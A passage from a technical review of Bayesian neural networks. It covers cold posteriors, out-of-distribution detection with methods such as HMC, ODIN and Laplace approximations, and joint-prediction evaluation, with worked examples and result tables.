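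Large networks can underfit at T = 1 because the average energy of posterior samples grows with the number of weights. If we approximate the posterior near a minimum of the energy U by a Gaussian over d weights, each weight adds T/2 on average, so samples have an average energy dT/2 above the minimum. For a network with 250,000 weights and 50,000 training images, the excess at T = 1 is 125,000, or 2.5 per image. If all of it fell on the likelihood, the probability of a typical training label would drop by a factor of e^2.5, or about 12. At T = 0.01 the factor is only 1.03. Much of the excess falls on the prior, in directions that the data don't constrain, so 2.5 is an upper limit under this approximation. The calculation still shows how, in a network with several weights per image, most posterior samples can fit the training data much worse than the best weights do.

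It also fits an experiment by Wenzel and colleagues in which deeper and wider fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 had lower optimal temperatures. Results on smaller training sets were less consistent. On IMDB, the posterior at T = 1 got worse quickly as the data shrank, as expected if the prior were dominating. On CIFAR-10, the T = 1 posterior held up well, while the log-likelihood of the SGD-trained network fell sharply.

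Underfitting is compatible with every explanation above except pure chance, since overestimated label noise, undercounted augmented images and an overheated sampler all make the sampled networks fit the training data poorly. Underfitting by individual networks can also be harmless. The HMC networks underfit on CIFAR-10, but their average still beat SGD because averaging removed many of their separate errors. Little remains to be explained on IMDB. For the original ResNet experiment, the most likely explanation is that augmentation gave the network more to fit without giving the likelihood more weight, and that the missing weight hurt performance because the labels were clean.

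### Whether a cold posterior is still Bayesian

Wenzel and colleagues regard cold posteriors as a sharp departure from Bayes' rule, since T = 0.1 amounts to pretending that every training example occurred ten times. They take a good score at T < 1 as a sign of some fault that researchers should find and fix. Wilson and Izmailov replied that a cold posterior is an ordinary posterior for a model with a different likelihood, an argument that Wenzel and colleagues reject.

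The reply holds exactly for the one-weight Gaussian example. Cooling the whole posterior to T = 0.1 gives the same distribution over w as applying Bayes' rule with a prior variance of 0.1 and a noise variance of 0.1. Cooling only the likelihood is the same as changing only the noise variance to 0.1. Adlam and colleagues prove the corresponding result for Gaussian process regression at any temperature, but add that classification has no direct equivalent.

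The obstacle in classification is that tempered probabilities no longer sum to one. At T = 1/2, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 become 0.25 and 0.25. Dividing by the sum repairs this, but the sum depends on the weights, so the division changes the posterior. The fix is to put the sum back in as part of the prior:

p(y | x, w)^(1/T) = [p(y | x, w)^(1/T) / Z(x, w)] × Z(x, w)

where Z(x, w) = Σₖ p(k | x, w)^(1/T). The term in brackets is a proper set of class probabilities. Z doesn't involve the label, so multiplying the old prior by Z for every training image gives a new prior that depends only on the inputs. In this sense Zhang is right that tempered posteriors are valid Bayesian posteriors for another combination of likelihood and prior.

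The new prior is strong. At T = 1/2, Z is 0.5 for a network that gives two classes probabilities of 0.5 each, and 0.98 for one that gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Over 100 training images, the prior favours the confident network by a factor of about 10²⁹ before any labels are observed. This may be closer to what people believe about clean photographs than an ordinary Gaussian prior is, which is roughly Adlam and colleagues' defence of cooling. It would be a bad assumption for medical scans on which experts disagree.

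The existence of such a prior proves little by itself. Wenzel and colleagues concede, about a similar construction of their own, that reweighting the prior can produce any desired posterior. The important question is whether anyone would have chosen the prior on its merits.

If the sharpened likelihood is the true one, predictions should use it too. At T = 1/2, a sampled network that gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 in a two-class problem would then have to predict 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. Researchers usually sample from the cold posterior but average the original probabilities, such as the 0.8 here. In the one-weight example, a new observation would have variance 0.12 under the model with both variances changed to 0.1, but combining the cold posterior with the old noise variance gives 1.02. So the cold posterior may be the posterior of a legitimate model even though the reported predictions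 don't come from any single model. Those predictions can still be good, and their less extreme probabilities may well be better calibrated.

### Choosing a temperature for more than one score

Lowering T makes the sampled networks individually more accurate on familiar data, but also more alike. This improves the model average until the loss of variety outweighs the gain in individual accuracy, and the point where that happens depends on the score used.

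For instance, suppose a model average at T = 1 is right on 90% of test inputs in a two-class problem, always with a confidence of 0.85. At T = 0.1 it is right on 88%, always with a confidence of 0.88. The log-likelihood is better at T = 1 (−0.336 against −0.367), but the ECE is better at T = 0.1 (zero against 0.05). Cooling has removed the underconfidence but lowered accuracy. The HMC results on IMDB have this pattern, and sampling varied networks at T = 1 commonly produces an underconfident average. Where the posterior underfits badly, as with augmented CIFAR-10 images, cooling can improve accuracy, log-likelihood and ECE together.

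Temperature scaling can correct general underconfidence without changing the posterior temperature T, so a better ECE alone is a poor reason to lower T. It makes more sense to choose T for the accuracy of the model average and the diversity of the models in it, then fit temperature scaling on held-out data.

Detection depends on disagreement between networks more than the other scores do. As T approaches zero within one region of the posterior, all the samples converge on the same weights, so mutual information goes to zero for every input, familiar or not. Cooling the whole posterior also shrinks the unused weights that make sampled networks respond differently to strange inputs. Those weights ruin accuracy on noisy images but may help detect strange ones, so the best temperature for corrupted images could be too cold for detection. In Fortuin and colleagues' experiments, cooling worsened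 detection for some networks and improved it for a ResNet, which suggests that no general rule will hold.

Researchers usually pick T by its score on a validation set. For Gaussian process regression, Adlam and colleagues show that this is equivalent to empirical Bayes, the common practice of using data to set the scale of a prior. This tuning takes a lot of computation for neural networks because every temperature needs a new sampling run, and cold runs need smaller steps. With the step sizes of the HMC test on IMDB and the usual rule for trajectory length, one sample takes about 22,000 leapfrog steps at T = 1 and 740,000 at T = 0.03. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* estimates that its experiments used more than 2,000 kWh of electricity, even with less exact samplers.

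PAC-Bayesian theory, which derives guarantees on test error from training error, gives T another role. Zhang points out that many of its bounds lead to the same training objective, which chooses a distribution q over weights to minimise

E_q[training loss] + T × D(q, prior)

where D measures how far q has moved from the prior. T sets the price of moving away from the prior to fit the data, and the theory can guide the choice of that price. The usual bounds apply to a network drawn at random from q, however. They give no credit for networks whose errors cancel in an average, so a temperature chosen this way may be colder than the best one for a BNN's averaged prediction.

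A validation set of familiar images has labels for measuring accuracy, log-likelihood and calibration, but no unfamiliar inputs for measuring out-of-distribution detection. T is usually chosen on such a set, so the choice doesn't take detection into account.

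## Detecting out-of-distribution inputs

A BNN is supposed to be usable for detecting unfamiliar inputs even if it saw none during training. The argument is that training data determine a network's function only near the training inputs. Many weight settings fit the data, so the predictions of networks drawn from the posterior should agree near the training inputs and disagree elsewhere. An input on which they disagree is therefore probably unfamiliar. A single SGD-trained network provides no disagreement to measure. If the argument holds, this is a strong reason to prefer a BNN.

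### Where the argument can fail

*Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021) gives a simple counterexample to the idea that data determine the function only near the training inputs. Suppose a model contains only two functions, g and h, which differ at every input. On each training image, g gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and h gives it 0.1. If g and h start out equally likely, five images make the odds 9⁵ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1, in favour of g. Nearly every posterior sample is then g, so nearly all samples agree on every input, including those unlike the training images.

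A neural network can represent far more than two functions, and many of them fit any given training set. But the posterior also depends on the prior, and the prior may give most of its probability to functions that fit the data and behave alike elsewhere. A follow-up paper, *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021), shows this with 35 noisy points from a sine wave. One model had a prior over smooth functions, and the other had a prior over functions that were both smooth and periodic. The periodic model had about half the test error (0.014 against 0.029), but its uncertainty stayed low far outside the range of the training data, because its prior implied that the wave would continue.

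D'Angelo and Henning conclude that good generalisation and good detection can conflict. Prior knowledge improves predictions by ruling out functions, which leaves fewer functions that differ on unfamiliar inputs. The example proves that the conflict can occur, but because it uses a one-dimensional curve, we can infer little from it about how severe the conflict is for photographs.

Disagreement among posterior samples also does not reliably indicate that an input is unfamiliar, because samples can disagree on familiar inputs, as the HMC samples did on some CIFAR-10 test images. D'Angelo and Henning found a similar case with an exact posterior for handwritten digits, where an ordinary test digit had much higher uncertainty than a photograph of clothing. However, they chose the most uncertain digit and the least uncertain clothing image, and any imperfect detector will rank some such pairs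 in the wrong order. A detector is better judged by how often it makes this error, which AUROC measures.

### HMC and two specialised detectors

In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues tested how well the networks they had trained on CIFAR-10 detected unfamiliar images. These images came either from CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs, or from SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. The researchers compared HMC with a deep ensemble and two methods designed for out-of-distribution detection.

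ODIN, which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2017, slightly changes each image to raise a trained network's confidence and divides the logits by a large number. The change tends to raise confidence more for in-distribution images than for out-of-distribution ones, so the highest class probability afterwards separates the two groups better.

The Mahalanobis detector, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018, fits a Gaussian to the hidden-layer values that a trained network produces for each class. It then measures how far a new image's values lie from the nearest class centre, relative to the spread of the training data, and treats a large distance as a sign that the image may be out of distribution.

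| Unfamiliar images | HMC | Deep ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.882 |
| SVHN | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.967 | 0.991 |

HMC had a higher AUROC than the ensemble on both datasets, but only by 0.004 on CIFAR-100. If each test set had 10,000 images, the sampling error in each AUROC is about 0.003, so that lead could easily be chance. The lead of 0.028 on SVHN is more convincing.

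The house numbers in SVHN look nothing like animals or vehicles, so they should be easier to detect than CIFAR-100 images. The specialised methods did detect them much more accurately. On SVHN, the Mahalanobis detector put fewer than 1% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 12% for HMC. The ensemble scored the same on both datasets, and HMC did only slightly better on SVHN than on CIFAR-100. The network's hidden layers evidently contain information about whether an input is unfamiliar that output confidence does not capture, even when averaged over many networks.

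The table doesn't include a single SGD-trained network scored by its ordinary confidence, so we can't tell how much HMC improved on standard training, or whether any improvement came from the posterior rather than from averaging predictions. The detection score for HMC was the confidence of the averaged prediction. Mutual information, which measures disagreement between samples, would have tested the argument for BNNs more directly.

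### A kernel decides where uncertainty grows

Henning and colleagues argue that even the exact posterior need not be good at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, so imperfect sampling may not explain HMC's modest scores. They study infinitely wide networks, for which the posterior in a regression problem can be computed exactly.

Each output of a very wide network is a sum of contributions from many hidden units with independent random weights. By the central limit theorem, such a sum approaches a Gaussian, and with suitably scaled weight variances the whole function becomes a Gaussian process. The architecture and the weight variances determine its kernel k(x, x′). After training, the variance of the function at a new input x\* is

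v(x\*) = k(x\*, x\*) − k\*ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k\*

Here k\* is the vector of kernel values between x\* and each training input, K is the matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and s² is the noise variance. The first term is the uncertainty before training, and the second is the reduction due to the training data. The training labels do not appear, so only the kernel, the noise variance and the training inputs determine where the uncertainty is high.

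The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/2) in one dimension, is the best suited to detection. Its prior variance is 1 everywhere, and a training point reduces the posterior variance only at nearby inputs. The posterior variance is therefore low where training data are dense and close to 1 elsewhere, which is what detection needs.

The kernel of a network with rectified linear units (ReLU) behaves differently. Take one input, one infinitely wide hidden layer whose weights and biases have variance 1, and output weights whose variance is 2 divided by the number of hidden units. With no output bias, the kernel is

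k(x, x′) = (1/π) √((1 + x²)(1 + x′²)) [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]

where θ is the angle between the vectors (1, x) and (1, x′). Suppose the only training inputs are −2 and 2, observed without noise.

| New input | Distance to nearest training input | Variance, RBF kernel | Variance, ReLU kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

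The RBF variance rises with distance from the data, but the ReLU variance does not always. The input 0, in the middle of a gap in the training data, is as far from the nearest training input as 4 is, yet the ReLU network is nearly twice as uncertain at 4. It is also slightly more certain at 0 than at 3.5, which is closer to the data, so a detector that used this variance would rank 0 as more in-distribution than 3.5.

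The cause is the prior variance, which is 1 + x² for this network, or 1 at x = 0 and 13.25 at x = 3.5. Training on the data reduces the variance by 97% at x = 3.5 and by only 61% at x = 0, but the variance at x = 0 starts so low that it still ends up lower than at x = 3.5. The variance does grow far outside the training range, reaching 11.5 at x = 10, so the ReLU kernel fails in the gap rather than at large distances.

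### How far the kernel argument reaches

Henning and colleagues found the same problem in two dimensions. They placed 50 training points in two concentric rings, so a good detector should flag both the empty centre and the space between the rings. An RBF kernel did so, but infinitely wide ReLU networks did not. They also used HMC to sample finite networks, and even at moderate widths the uncertainty resembled that of the infinite version. The finite-width result matters because networks used in practice are finite, though these test problems were tiny.

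Different neural networks can have different kernels. D'Angelo and Henning show that hidden units with a cosine activation, or units that respond to distance from a learned centre, give kernels related to the RBF kernel. In another small experiment, they changed only whether the prior variance shrank with layer width. Both versions fitted the data well, but their uncertainty away from the data was very different. We therefore can't tell from good test predictions which prior will be useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

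The results on images complicate the argument. D'Angelo and Henning split MNIST into pairs of digits, such as 0 and 1, and treated each pair as a regression problem with labels −1 and 1 so that they could compute the exact posterior. They trained on 1,000 images and used the variance to detect either the other eight digits or images from FashionMNIST.

| Kernel | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, FashionMNIST |
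|---|---|---|
| RBF, length scale 1 | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF, length scale 5 | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| RBF, length scale 10 | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 0.884 | 0.995 |

The ReLU kernel had no theoretical justification as a detector, but it matched the RBF kernel on digits and did slightly better on clothing. D'Angelo and Henning explain that pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity between images. Some unfamiliar images were closer to the training digits than some ordinary test digits were. The length scale sets how quickly the RBF kernel falls with distance, so no choice of length scale could separate the two groups completely.

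The kernel argument therefore shows that exact Bayesian inference does not guarantee good detection, but not that BNNs detect unfamiliar images badly. A prior that tracks distance is also useful only if the distance matches what people mean by similar. The Mahalanobis detector measures distance between hidden-layer values instead of pixels, which may be why it did so well on house numbers.

Researchers who propose new approximations to the posterior often report detection scores as evidence that the approximation is good. D'Angelo and Henning object that this is valid only if the exact posterior is known to detect well on the same task. For the CIFAR-10 network that Izmailov and colleagues sampled, HMC scored 0.881 on SVHN. An approximation that scored 0.95 on that task would detect better than HMC, but it would probably match the posterior less closely.

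### Why ReLU networks become confident far away

A more basic problem is that even a single ReLU network can make high-confidence predictions far from its training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for almost every direction in input space. The network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If we multiply an input by an ever larger number α, it eventually stays in one region. From then on, the differences between logits grow linearly with α, unless two classes have exactly the same linear function there.

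Suppose that, along one such direction, the logit for "cat" is 2α + 1 and the logit for "dog" is 1.5α + 1.5. At α = 1, both logits are 3 and each class has a probability of 0.5. At α = 10, the logits differ by 4.5 and the probability of "cat" is 0.989. At α = 20, the probability is 0.9999, although the input has not become more like a cat.

Temperature scaling lowers the probability at a given α but does not stop it from approaching 1 as α grows. With τ = 2, the probability at α = 20 falls to 0.991. Hein and colleagues also prove that a classifier made of radial basis functions approaches equal probabilities for all classes far from the training data, because each of its units responds only to inputs near a training point. The overconfidence therefore comes from the ReLU architecture and is not shared by all classifiers.

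The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, because pixel values are bounded and an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues still found noise images within the permitted range that produced high confidence. Even so, the theorem is better evidence about measurements with no natural upper limit, such as sensor readings, than about photographs of house numbers given to a CIFAR-10 classifier.

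### What an uncertain last layer changes

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) shows that uncertainty in the last layer alone is enough to stop confidence from approaching 1. The paper studies binary classifiers in which all layers but the last are fixed and turn an input x into a list of features φ. The last-layer weights have a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, which the last-layer Laplace approximation can supply.

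The logit then has mean μᵀφ and variance φᵀΣφ. Averaging the predicted probability over this distribution gives approximately the probability for a single corrected logit:

z = μᵀφ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ)

Far from the data, multiplying the input by α multiplies the features by roughly α. The numerator therefore grows like α. The variance grows like α², so the square root in the denominator also grows like α, and the ratio levels off.

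Suppose an input has a mean logit of 2 with variance 1, and that its features scale exactly with α.

| | Single network, confidence | Uncertain last layer, confidence | Variance of logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 0.881 | 0.845 | 1 |
| α = 10 | above 0.99999999 | 0.959 | 100 |
| α → ∞ | 1 | 0.961 | unbounded |

The limit depends on how uncertain the weights are in the direction of the features. If the variance at α = 1 were 25 instead of 1, confidence would never exceed about 0.65.

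A limit on confidence does not ensure that a detector will flag distant inputs. In the table, the averaged confidence rises from 0.845 to 0.961 as the input moves away, so a detector that flags low confidence would rate the distant input as more familiar than the original. The logit variance rises from 1 to 100, so a detector that flags high variance would rank the two inputs correctly. The choice of score therefore matters as much as the uncertain layer, and a score that measures disagreement has a clear advantage here.

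The method is convenient because it works on an already trained network. With two classes, this approximation never changes the predicted class, so accuracy stays the same. The prior variance has to be chosen carefully. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that increasing it lowers confidence, and that as it goes to zero, confidence returns to that of the single network. But a very large prior variance also makes the network underconfident on familiar inputs.

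Their proof covers two classes and inputs far from the training data, though experiments suggested that the benefit extends to more classes. A later paper, *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2021), acknowledges that no such guarantee exists for unfamiliar inputs relatively close to the training data. Most image benchmarks, including CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, probably use inputs of this kind.

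### Training on unfamiliar examples

The 2021 paper starts by observing that BNNs often detect unfamiliar inputs less well than specialised non-Bayesian methods. On images of random noise, a Laplace approximation, variational inference and a deep ensemble all remained too confident, although their accuracy and confidence on familiar images were similar to those of the best method, Outlier Exposure. This method, which Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2019, adds unrelated images to the training set and trains the network to give every class the same probability on them.

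Kristiadi and colleagues suspected that the unrelated training images explained the gap, not a weakness of Bayesian inference. They gave BNNs such images in four ways:

- An extra "none" class. Every unrelated image gets this label, and the usual likelihood needs no other change.
- Soft labels. Every label becomes a list of probabilities. An unrelated image gets equal probabilities for all classes, and a Dirichlet distribution supplies the likelihood.
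- Mixed labels. Familiar images keep their ordinary labels and likelihood, and only unrelated images get soft labels.
- All labels at once. Each unrelated image enters the data once with every possible label, which turns the Outlier Exposure loss into a likelihood.

The last method discourages confident predictions on unrelated images because uniform class probabilities give a higher likelihood. With ten classes, a network that gives every class 0.1 has a total log-likelihood of 10 × log 0.1 = −23.0 over the ten copies of an image, while a network that gives one class 0.91 and the others 0.01 each has −41.5. However, the posterior treats one image as ten observations, so this method is harder to justify than the "none" class as a description of how data arise.

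Kristiadi and colleagues report that the BNNs trained in these ways were competitive with recent non-Bayesian methods and could outperform one that also trained on unrelated images. The "none" class was the simplest method and the best. These results support their explanation of the gap, but they also weaken the original case for BNNs. If a BNN needs examples of unfamiliar inputs to detect others well, its posterior was not uncertain enough about such inputs when trained on familiar data alone.

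Bayesian averaging may still help after training with Outlier Exposure. In a two-dimensional illustration, a single network trained this way was suitably uncertain near the data but became overconfident again beyond the region that contained the unrelated examples. BNNs with a Laplace approximation were less confident there, which is consistent with the 2020 theorem.

Detectors are also hard to compare when some have had access to unfamiliar examples. Hein and colleagues note that ODIN's evaluation used different settings for each test dataset. Tuning a detector on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, requires knowing in advance that the unfamiliar inputs will be house numbers. If the ODIN scores in the HMC table depend on such tuning, part of ODIN's lead on SVHN comes from this knowledge.

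Hein and colleagues train on artificial noise, which avoids the need to collect unrelated photographs. Half of each batch consists of noise images, and training lowers the network's highest probability on them. A stronger version searches near each noise image for the image that makes the network most confident, and trains on that instead. They report lower confidence on noise and on unrelated datasets, with test error close to that of standard training. Training on noise helps with unanticipated types of unfamiliar input, but only to the extent that what the network learns from noise carries over to real images.

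Priors on functions raise the same issue because they need a measurement set of inputs. D'Angelo and Henning point out that specifying these inputs in advance is conceptually close to training on unfamiliar data.

### Small training sets and scores from logits

A BNN's advantage might be larger when labeled data are scarce, since more functions then fit the data. Raina and Schmah tested this in 2025 with MNIST training sets of 500, 1,000 and 5,000 images and a CIFAR-10 training set of 5,000 images. Their BNNs used mean-field variational inference and averaged 500 sampled networks. On CIFAR-10, both the BNN and the single network started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Each type of network had to detect images from four other datasets.

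Raina and Schmah compute some scores directly from the logits, because turning logits into probabilities discards information. Logits of 12, 2 and 2 give the same probabilities as logits of 10, 0 and 0, since the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The highest logit distinguishes the two cases, and a low value suggests that the input is out-of-distribution. For a BNN, they average the logits over the sampled networks before computing the score.

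Another of their scores, the k-nearest-neighbour distance, measures how far an input's full logit vector is from that of its kth-closest training image. They also propose a class-aware version that adds the distance to the nearest class and subtracts the average distance to the other classes. An input roughly equally far from every class therefore looks more suspicious than one that clearly belongs to a single class.

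The table gives the average AUROC over the four unfamiliar datasets.

| Score | MNIST, 1,000 images: single / BNN | MNIST, 5,000 images: single / BNN | CIFAR-10, 5,000 images: single / BNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.733 / 0.918 | 0.794 / 0.956 | 0.905 / 0.912 |
| Highest logit | 0.504 / 0.935 | 0.761 / 0.964 | 0.907 / 0.926 |
| Neighbour distance | 0.854 / 0.865 | 0.922 / 0.925 | 0.818 / 0.813 |
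| Neighbour distance with classes | 0.870 / 0.938 | 0.940 / 0.964 | 0.903 / 0.909 |

The BNN had the higher average in all but one comparison, and by a wide margin for entropy and the highest logit on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the differences were small, but for the best scores they had a noticeable practical effect. When the threshold on the highest logit was set to catch 95% of unfamiliar images, the BNN wrongly flagged 28% of familiar images, compared with 33% for the single network.

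The MNIST result depends heavily on a weak baseline. With 500 training images, the single network's highest logit had an AUROC of only 0.056 on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. This means the highest logit was nearly always larger for Omniglot characters than for MNIST digits. Omniglot characters are usually black on white, while MNIST digits are white on black. If Raina and Schmah kept these colours, the Omniglot images had many more bright pixels, which tend to produce larger logits.

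The single network was also less accurate. With 1,000 images, it classified 88.3% of test digits correctly, compared with 95.2% for the BNN. Accuracy can't explain the whole gap in detection, because with 5,000 images the two were similarly accurate (97.0% and 97.9%) but their average detection scores using entropy still differed by 0.162. Switching the single network from entropy to neighbour distance with classes closed most of that gap, raising its average from 0.794 to 0.940. The BNN's average with entropy was 0.956.

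The comparison doesn't include a deep ensemble, and averaging alone could account for much of the gain, since large ensembles of BNNs were barely better at detection than ensembles of ordinary networks in Jordahn and colleagues' 2025 tests. Raina and Schmah also multiplied the KL term by 0.1, so they fitted the MNIST BNN at T = 0.1 rather than T = 1.

Pretraining may matter more than the choice between a BNN and a single network, at least for detecting images that are very different from the training data. Raina and Schmah fine-tuned a single pretrained network on at most 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and it detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.908 using entropy. HMC had reached 0.881 with 40,960 training images and no pretraining. HMC did better on CIFAR-100, with 0.857 compared with 0.827 for the fine-tuned network. The comparison is rough because the networks and scores differ between the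 studies.

On MNIST with 5,000 images, mutual information averaged 0.953, almost the same as the BNN's entropy. On CIFAR-10, it averaged only 0.687, far below every other score in the table, and on images of textures it was barely better than chance at 0.564. Raina and Schmah attribute this to the simple Gaussian prior they used for CIFAR-10. Another possible cause is that the sampled networks stayed so close to the pretrained weights that they made nearly the same predictions everywhere. Either way, the BNN's good entropy and logit scores on CIFAR-10 did not come from the disagreement among sampled networks that is supposed to make BNNs good detectors.

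## What good scores do not show about uncertainty

A BNN can score well for a different reason than expected, as Raina and Schmah's did on CIFAR-10. Separate tests are needed to show that a method approximates the posterior well, that a model can tell ignorance from noise, or that its confidence is reliable on the inputs a user cares about. Papers on BNNs often take good scores as evidence for these conclusions.

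### Closeness to the posterior

Log-likelihood does measure how closely a method's predictions match the exact Bayesian ones if the true function is a draw from the prior and the labels follow the assumed likelihood. In that case, no forecast based on the training data has a better expected log-likelihood than the exact model average, and a method's expected shortfall equals the KL divergence of its predictions from the exact ones. Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, use this identity to show that log-likelihood and KL divergence rank methods identically. With real photographs, nobody knows that the prior is right, and the failures on corrupted images show that it can be badly wrong.

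Izmailov and colleagues measured closeness directly, with their HMC predictions as the reference. *Agreement* is the share of test images on which a method and HMC choose the same class. *Total variation* compares all the class probabilities. For each image it is

½ Σₖ | p_HMC(k) − p(k) |

averaged over the test set. If HMC gives three classes 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and another method gives them 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the total variation is 0.20.

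| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Agreement, CIFAR-10 | Total variation, CIFAR-10 | Agreement, corrupted | Total variation, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, one network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% | 0.334 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.5% | 0.245 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.0% | 0.214 |
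| SGLD with momentum and cyclical steps | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 80.9% | 0.194 |
| HMC, one chain against the other two | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% | 0.133 |

(Izmailov and colleagues write that the ensemble came closer to HMC than SGLD did by total variation on CIFAR-10, but their own numbers show the reverse.)

On ordinary test images, a method's accuracy is a fair guide to how close it is to HMC, but its calibration is a much worse one. The cyclical sampler came closest to HMC and matched its accuracy, while the single SGD-trained network was the farthest from HMC and the least accurate. Mean-field variational inference was among the best-calibrated methods, yet only the single network was farther from HMC. HMC itself was underconfident, so a method that copied it perfectly would have been less well calibrated than variational inference.

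Classifiers with similar accuracy can also make very different predictions. SGLD's accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of HMC's, but two classifiers with these accuracies could agree on anywhere from 79.0% to 99.7% of the images, depending on whether they make the same mistakes. Predictions can also differ when calibration is equally good. Suppose one classifier has a confidence of 0.90 on half of its images and 0.70 on the rest, and is right at exactly those rates. Another predicts the same classes with a confidence of 0.80 throughout. Both have an ECE of zero, but with two classes the total variation between their predictions is 0.10, about the same as between HMC and the best sampler.

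On corrupted images, methods closer to HMC were sometimes less accurate. A cyclical sampler that, like Wenzel and colleagues' sampler, also rescales the weights' directions was slightly closer to HMC than plain SGLD was (0.205 against 0.214), but less accurate (73.4% against 78.8%). A researcher who chose between the two by their accuracy on corrupted images would therefore have picked the worse approximation of HMC.

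The HMC reference is also imperfect, since its chains agree on only 86% of corrupted images. The ranking of methods by closeness to HMC may also depend on the implementation, because Seligmann and colleagues found that a newer form of variational inference came closer to HMC than a deep ensemble did. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) notes that networks with uncertainty over only some of their weights have high accuracy and low calibration error, but leaves open whether their predictions differ significantly from those of the full BNN.

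### A fair coin and a trick coin

Strictly proper scores give some evidence that a model's probabilities reflect its uncertainty, since overstating confidence can't raise the log-likelihood the model expects. But they don't show whether a probability of 0.5 comes from noise in the data or from the model's ignorance. The difference matters when the model can learn from more data, which can reduce its ignorance but not the noise.

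*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen et al., 2021) illustrates this with two coins. We know that one is fair. The other is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. The probability of heads on a single toss is 0.5 for both coins. The probability of two heads in a row is 0.25 for the fair coin but 0.5 for the trick coin, because if the trick coin lands heads once, it always will.

Suppose we win £1 for every head in ten tosses and may choose a coin before each toss. Tossing the fair coin every time wins £5 on average. It is better to toss the trick coin first, keep using it if it lands heads, and otherwise switch to the fair coin. Half the time, this wins £10. The other half, it wins nothing on the first toss and an average of £4.50 on the other nine, so the overall average is £7.25. We could not find this plan from the single-toss probabilities alone, because the probability of heads is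 one half for both coins.

Scores that judge one prediction at a time can't tell the two coins apart. A *joint prediction*, which gives a probability to several labels together, can. For a BNN with M sampled networks it is

p(y₁, …, y_τ | x₁, …, x_τ) ≈ (1/M) Σₘ Πᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, wₘ)

The joint score multiplies the probabilities each network gives to the τ labels before averaging over networks, so each network has to account for all τ labels with the same weights. If a coin has two heads, the description "fair" gets a joint log score of log 0.25 = −1.386 on two tosses, and "trick" gets log 0.5 = −0.693. If the coin is fair and lands heads and then tails, "trick" scores minus infinity because it gave that outcome a probability of zero. The joint score therefore also penalizes a model that mistakes noise for ignorance.

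Joint predictions can matter even without any learning. Wen and colleagues describe a service that recommends two films to a user who is equally likely to be one of two types. Film 1 suits the first type almost perfectly and the second not at all, and film 2 does the reverse, so an unknown user likes each with probability 0.5. Films 3 and 4 have broader appeal, and the user likes each with probability 0.62. If the service picks the films with the highest individual probabilities, it recommends 3 and 4, and the user dislikes both about 13.5% of the time. If it recommends 1 and 2 instead, the user almost certainly likes one of them.

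Wen and colleagues also prove that, for any reward between 0 and 1 that depends on τ labels, acting on a method's joint predictions reduces expected reward by at most √(2d), where d is the expected KL divergence from the exact joint predictions. The bound is loose, since a divergence of 0.02 still allows a loss of 0.2. But a small enough joint divergence guarantees a small loss for every decision of this kind, while a small single-label divergence does so only for decisions that depend on one label.

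### Scoring ten labels at once

The Neural Testbed compares methods on artificial problems with two-dimensional inputs and two classes. A random network with two hidden layers of 50 units generates the labels, so the true probabilities are known. Each method trains on 1 to 1,000 examples. A method's loss is the average log probability of the test labels under the generating network, minus their average log probability under the method.

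| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Loss, one label | Loss, ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.793 | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.792 | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Variational inference | 0.792 | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.790 | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic-gradient MCMC | 0.796 | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods score nearly the same on accuracy, ECE and the loss on one label, but their joint losses on ten labels differ clearly. By the chain rule of probability, the joint loss is the sum of ten single-label losses, where the method can use the earlier labels to predict each new one. A single network can't learn from the earlier labels without retraining, so its loss on ten labels is roughly ten times its loss on one. Stochastic-gradient MCMC does much better because it can give more weight to the sampled networks that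 predicted the earlier labels well.

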